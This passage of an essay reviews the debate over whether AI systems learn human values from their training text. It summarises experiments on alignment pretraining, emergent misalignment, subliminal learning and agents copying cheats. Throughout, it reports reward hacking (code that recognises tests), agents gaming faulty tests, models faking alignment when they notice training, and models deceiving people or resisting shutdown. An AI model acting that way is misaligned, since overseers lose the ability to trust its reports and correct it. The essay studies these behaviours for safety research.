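Pope described a rat experiment that shows how much inborn machinery can do. Researchers sprayed extremely salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats immediately went to the sprayer for salt, even though all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope accepts Byrnes's explanation that part of the brain learns during life which things predict a salty taste, and that an inborn rule makes those things attractive when the body needs salt.

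A preference can reverse without any new experience of reward. Pope sees a parallel in labelled pretraining text, because a developer can use the labels to switch a model between kinds of behaviour it has learned. But the developer has to provide the switch, since text can describe hunger or sympathy in detail without giving a model the system that activates them.

Byrnes guesses that the drives behind compassion and similar feelings would fill hundreds of lines of code, which nobody knows how to write. Pope and Belrose stress that inborn drives are simple. Sotala suggests that researchers may find simple drives fairly easy to reproduce in a model, since they can experiment on it and look inside it. This will remain unproven until somebody identifies the drives.

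Developers may not need to reproduce infant drives, though, if a model can learn adult values directly from adults' judgements. Byrnes points out that training on human feedback captures the preferences of adults, which are very different from infant drives. He contrasts an adult's sense of humour with the inborn mechanism for laughter, which he thinks involves hormones and poorly understood signals deep in the brain. He meant this as a criticism of the essay, but Pope could also use it in his defence.

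Marks suggests that people may come to care about one another partly because they have to get along with many others who are about as capable as they are. AI systems will deal with many other AI systems, so if the comparison with people holds, they could learn to care about each other rather than about us. Neither built-in drives nor training on human text would settle this difficulty.

### Predicting values and holding them

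A pretrained language model outputs whatever it expects to come next. Byrnes argues that a child cannot imitate people in this way, because predicting the sound of a word is different from moving one's mouth to say it. Children imitate because they want to, and past reward has shaped that desire. A discussion in *Nature less than nurture for AIs* describes the odd result that would follow if someone tried to raise a model like a child. When a loving mother says "How are", the model finishes her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?", whereas a child would learn to answer her.

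Belrose replied that none of these differences seemed relevant to safety, and that people don't have a sharp division between what they expect and what they want. As an example of the two blurring, Sotala described a police officer who is fixated on the possibility of having to shoot and may fire after the suspect has surrendered. Byrnes answered that finding some prediction in the brain is not enough, because safety depends on how the whole system works.

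The difference between how models and children imitate people partly supports Pope's case. Human text can shape a model's behaviour even if the model has no desire to copy people, so text may affect a model more directly than a parent's example affects a child. Byrnes himself thinks that most of a language model's behavioural tendencies come from pretraining. But the text includes cruel and dishonest people as well as kind ones, and a model that predicts it well must be able to imitate them all, so pretraining alone does not determine which of them the assistant will resemble.

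In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Soares wrote that no one had ever disputed that AI would be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part is making it care. He imagined an AI that had learned to think like the mathematician John von Neumann from an extensive record of his thoughts. It might reason, as von Neumann would have in its place, that it is not human, that alien beings are trying to use it, and that it should find out what it really wants before helping them. Because its motives differ from von Neumann's, the same habits of thought would lead it to different conclusions.

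Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the essay, and that its point was that human values are easy to learn and easy to "hook up to decision making", so an AI would be aligned before it was capable of destroying civilization. Another commenter objected that the essay's examples were about judging actions and grasping moral rules, which is not the same as caring. That objection is correct about the examples. A model that learns human values early also might not keep them, since once it is more capable it might score equally well in training with different goals.

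Pope outlined a better answer on AXRP. He said that people's values affect which plans occur to them, as well as how they rank those plans. Someone who wants to get a person's mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her clear. A model that writes plans by continuing human text will tend to produce the firefighter plan too. In this limited sense, predicting what people would do is the same as acting on their values. The overlap should shrink as developers reward models for results, because training will then favour any plan that works, including ones no person would have considered.

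Behaviour is evidence too. Another commenter on Soares's post argued that when a stranger helps us, we take it as some sign that they care, even though they might have another motive. GPT-4 carried out tasks for its users as well as describing them, and the commenter thought this was some evidence that it cared, though not much. The comparison is imperfect because we already know a lot about why people help one another.

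Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training on human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but they say "this doesn't help much." In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected. The monkeys' chances become astronomically better but remain hopeless. They argue that an AI might end up with drives loosely related to kindness, but that people would do well only if it cared in exactly the right way. As evidence that current models have strange internal mechanisms, they say that ChatGPT seems to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic.

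The monkey example illustrates the argument but does not support it, because the odds depend on how small the target is, which is the point in dispute. ChatGPT's behaviour is a serious failure, but it could also come from a tendency to flatter and agree, which is common in people. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers "effectively zero empirical research" for the claim that current methods produce fundamentally alien motives. It adds that a theory which makes predictions only about superintelligent AI cannot be tested on earlier systems.

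### Whether learned values would last

If models get their values from data, new data may give them different values. Mowshowitz raised this objection to Pope's April essay, and it becomes more serious as models learn more from their own attempts at tasks and less from human writing. The essay had already acknowledged that AIs that keep refining their own training data are riskier, but Pope expected developers to handle most changes in method through ordinary engineering.

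Byrnes has a related concern, because he expects future AIs to keep learning, like the founder of a new company who has to learn about dozens of unfamiliar subjects. Tests before release would then show only what the AI was like at the start. He says the fair comparison for this learning is the way a person's values can change over years, not the effect of reading the morning paper.

Sotala was less worried about this. Realizing how much advanced AI might transform the world did not change how he brushed his teeth, and hardly changed which people he felt safe around. Adults tend to keep most of their habits and attachments. But the same inborn drives act on them throughout their lives, which may help keep their values steady. A model that moves from human text to long periods of learning on its own would have to keep its values steady without those drives.

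### Whether AI needs humanlike motives to be safe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), accepts part of each side's case. He thinks pretraining plausibly gives models humanlike concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. He also complains that people who worry about alignment treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence but ignore good behaviour. He says that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing a task. Still, he finds it quite plausible that their motives would look strange if we really understood them, and that this will remain true of more powerful systems.

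Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, denies that strange motives must lead to disaster. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a worthless future if it pursued them hard enough. He therefore thinks developers should avoid building AIs that pursue long-term goals of their own. They need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize power, even when it has the chance. Its reasons for refusing could be quite unlike a human's. He compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

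This makes the target much larger than in the *Hamlet* comparison, so Pope's side does not have to show that models acquire human values in full. But strange motives are harder to predict. We can often guess how a decent person will behave in a new situation because we know roughly what motivates them. With an AI whose reasons are alien, developers would have to rely on its past behaviour, which may be a poor guide to what it does when it first has a real opportunity to take power. Carlsmith thinks the approach might work, but he calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on it with AIs that are smarter than people.

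## Evidence from experiments on language models: does training text set a model's values?

Pope's 2023 writing makes several claims about AI models that researchers can test. One is that a model's values depend far more on its data than on its architecture or its optimizer, the rule that updates its weights. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he predicts that replacing Adam, a standard optimizer, with a newer one called LION would have very little effect on how nice a language model is. Another claim is that alignment methods will keep working as models become more capable. Pope lists eight methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. He did not test this, but he suggested picking one item from each list at random and measuring whether the advance makes the method less effective.

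Pope's third claim is that feedback loops make it riskier to train models on other models' output. His basic rule is that training a model to do something in one situation makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. He thought the longer-term effects of training each model on its predecessors' output would be harder to predict.

Most of the relevant experiments address the first claim by changing the training text while keeping the architecture fixed, so they can show that the text matters but not that it matters more than architecture.

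### Changing what models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the main controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), comparing four models with 6.9 billion weights each. All four trained on about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a late stage of pretraining called midtraining.

The models differed only in the text about AI in their pretraining data. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines, which removed about 9 percent of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents that made up about 1 percent of the total. These were news stories, research papers, science fiction and other formats that described AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's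 documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions that asked them to choose between a good and a bad action. In every question, the bad action would help an AI with many possible goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, which were based on articles and similar sources. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, so that they could see whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

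| Text about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40 to 6 percent is the most impressive result, because the model had read no documents written for those questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent only took the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. There was no rise on the textbook questions.

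All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept its advantage. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, which is not what we'd expect if models simply copied the AI behaviour described in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

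Adding the good documents only in the last 1 percent of base training worked nearly as well after post-training as adding them throughout. If pretraining resembled an upbringing, we might expect early influences to matter more.

These were small models answering short multiple-choice questions, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. The experiment also varied text about AI, whereas Pope's claim is about human text in general, and all four models were trained on enormous quantities of that. The filtered model offers a hint about this broader claim. It was trained on a great deal of text about people and little about AI, and it still chose badly on 22 to 31 percent of the questions. Some of those errors may be confusion, but human text evidently did not make a model of this size behave reliably well in the role of an AI. Training text about AI made a large difference to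 behavior in that role. Researchers have begun to try the method on particular values, such as compassion for animals in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026).

### Larger models and conflicting examples

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, OpenAI tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. After pretraining, the researchers trained the model on 340 million tokens of the documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, partly by reinforcement learning. They left out the usual safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

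On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the models ranked as expected, though with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, documents about bad AIs mostly helped as much as documents about good ones. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly between sets of training documents. The documents may therefore have worked mainly by making the topic of alignment more salient, rather than by giving the model a character to imitate. The experiment is close to the test Pope proposed, since it pairs an alignment method with an advance in ability. The method lost most of its effect, although a different or larger set of documents might have had a more lasting one.

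Other experiments show that earlier text can determine what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the models should behave. Models then given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The right background text might therefore help in cases like Soares's example of flattery, where a model could learn different lessons from users' approval alone.

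In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that such influence can be easy to undo. Their models had to choose ships for trading runs in a fictional world. The researchers first trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model, with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90 percent of the time if its first training text was about the charter. That figure fell to 13 percent when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter.

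Both versions of the charter model knew the rules and said they preferred following them to making a profit, so a developer who only interviewed them would have missed the change. When the researchers trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning instead of by example, it sometimes knew the value without acting on it, quoting the charter in its reasoning and then choosing the profitable ship.

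A model's actions are better evidence of its values than its answers to questions about them, but actions can mislead too. Tice and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model which recognizes it is in training will pretend to be aligned in order to protect other preferences. OpenAI warns that documents about alignment might simply make models better at noticing when someone is testing them. A low misbehaviour score is therefore weaker evidence about the goals of a very capable model than about those of a small one, and nearly all the carefully controlled evidence comes from small models.

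Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of leading companies. They also note that some effects of this kind of training survived both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in Anthropic's work (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026).

### What later training does to values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four models of 3 to 8 billion weights through post-training. They asked the models 550 questions about contested subjects such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The answers changed quickly once the models began training on example conversations. When one model trained on real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training.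 When the same model trained on synthetic instructions instead, it became more supportive but hardly more neutral.

Both shifts matched the data. About 72 percent of the relevant examples in the first set were neutral, and 67 percent in the second were supportive. This supports Pope's emphasis on data, especially since neither dataset was mainly meant to teach opinions. But it also shows that later data overrode whatever stance the models had from pretraining, at least in their outputs.

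The next stage, in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed the models' values little, because both answers in a typical pair expressed much the same values. When the researchers built pairs with opposing values, the outcome depended on the training algorithm. DPO strongly amplified a stance the model already leaned toward, while PPO, which penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, left its stance almost unchanged. The same data can therefore produce different values under different training methods. This doesn't refute Pope, whose claim was about architectures and optimizers such as Adam.

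Emergent misalignment is a harder case for Pope. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recount in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that in 2025, researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained model on examples of insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Other narrow datasets, including risky financial advice, had similar effects. Pope's rule predicts similar behaviour in similar situations, but a message about boredom has little in common with a programming task. He had also argued that any given part of the training data was unlikely to interfere catastrophically with alignment, since current methods worked despite the enormous variety of internet text.

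One explanation is that fine-tuning switches the model between characters it learned in pretraining, and that training on harmful answers makes cruel characters more likely to appear. According to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a review of this research, OpenAI traced the effect to pretraining documents about people such as war criminals and misogynists. If this is right, the model still gets its behaviour from human text, as Pope said, but a small amount of later data determines which people it resembles.

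Zhang and colleagues looked for traces of pretraining by comparing models' harmlessness scores on each question before and after narrow fine-tuning. Average scores usually changed, but the old and new scores had a correlation of about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores account for only about 9 percent of the variation in the new ones. The models' internal activity on reading a question, measured before the fine-tuning, predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation. So pretrained tendencies partly persist, but the new data also matter. The researchers add that fine-tuning may simply make a model forget its safety training, which would be overwriting rather than switching.

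If switching is the explanation, text about well-behaved AI might protect a model by making a good character its default. Kyle O’Brien, a co-author of *Alignment Pretraining*, later reported that such text did not protect models against fine-tuning on risky advice. But *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* reports that harmless fine-tuning did not erase the text's benefits. O’Brien and his colleagues have since tried pretraining models on text that explains away the bad behaviour they will meet in later training. He described the results as modestly positive and not ready for use in real products.

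Reward hacking can cause broad misalignment, as can training on harmful examples. A model reward hacks when it earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by writing code that recognizes a test and returns the expected answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to do this in its own reinforcement learning environments became misaligned in other ways too. Golechha, Black and Bloom studied the same problem at the UK AI Security Institute, outside a company's training system, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

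Telling a model during training that the hack is acceptable can prevent the wider damage. This again suggests switching, since a model may take on the character of a rule-breaker when it cheats against the rules but need not when it has permission. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether background reading could give the same protection. The researchers trained a 70-billion-weight model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The documents did not prevent the misalignment.

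These findings matter more than they would have in 2023, because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which favours whatever behaviour scores well. But reinforcement learning can also improve a model's values. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This fits Pope's advice not to reward AIs for bad actions, but it means that good values depend on the quality of the rewards as well as on the human text used earlier in training.

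### Traits that pass from one model to another

The 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning* seemed to support Pope's worry about models learning from other models. Researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. If traits can spread through data that shows no visible sign of them, developers cannot filter them out by reading the data.

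The effect now looks fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in open models with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when these instructions matched the ones used in training, but in 13 percent when the researchers removed them, close to the original rate of 9 percent. The 2025 paper had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them, so LoRA may not explain every case.

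Models can also influence one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid also instructed them not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. In some experiments, the agents could also read a file showing teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it.

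Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, 94 percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

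Vaid had expected agents to follow accepted behaviour much as people do, partly because they learn from human text. If so, models may pick up human conformity along with human kindness. But the shared file also contained code that worked, and many agents copied it even when it had no label of approval. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which Vaid thinks may partly reflect its alignment training.

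The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the agents' behaviour changed with their circumstances, possibly without any change in their underlying values. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent, so most of the effect did not carry over. The effect could last longer if developers used such work to train later models, as in the feedback loops Pope described. Vaid leaves open whether training on an accepted cheat would cause lasting misalignment.
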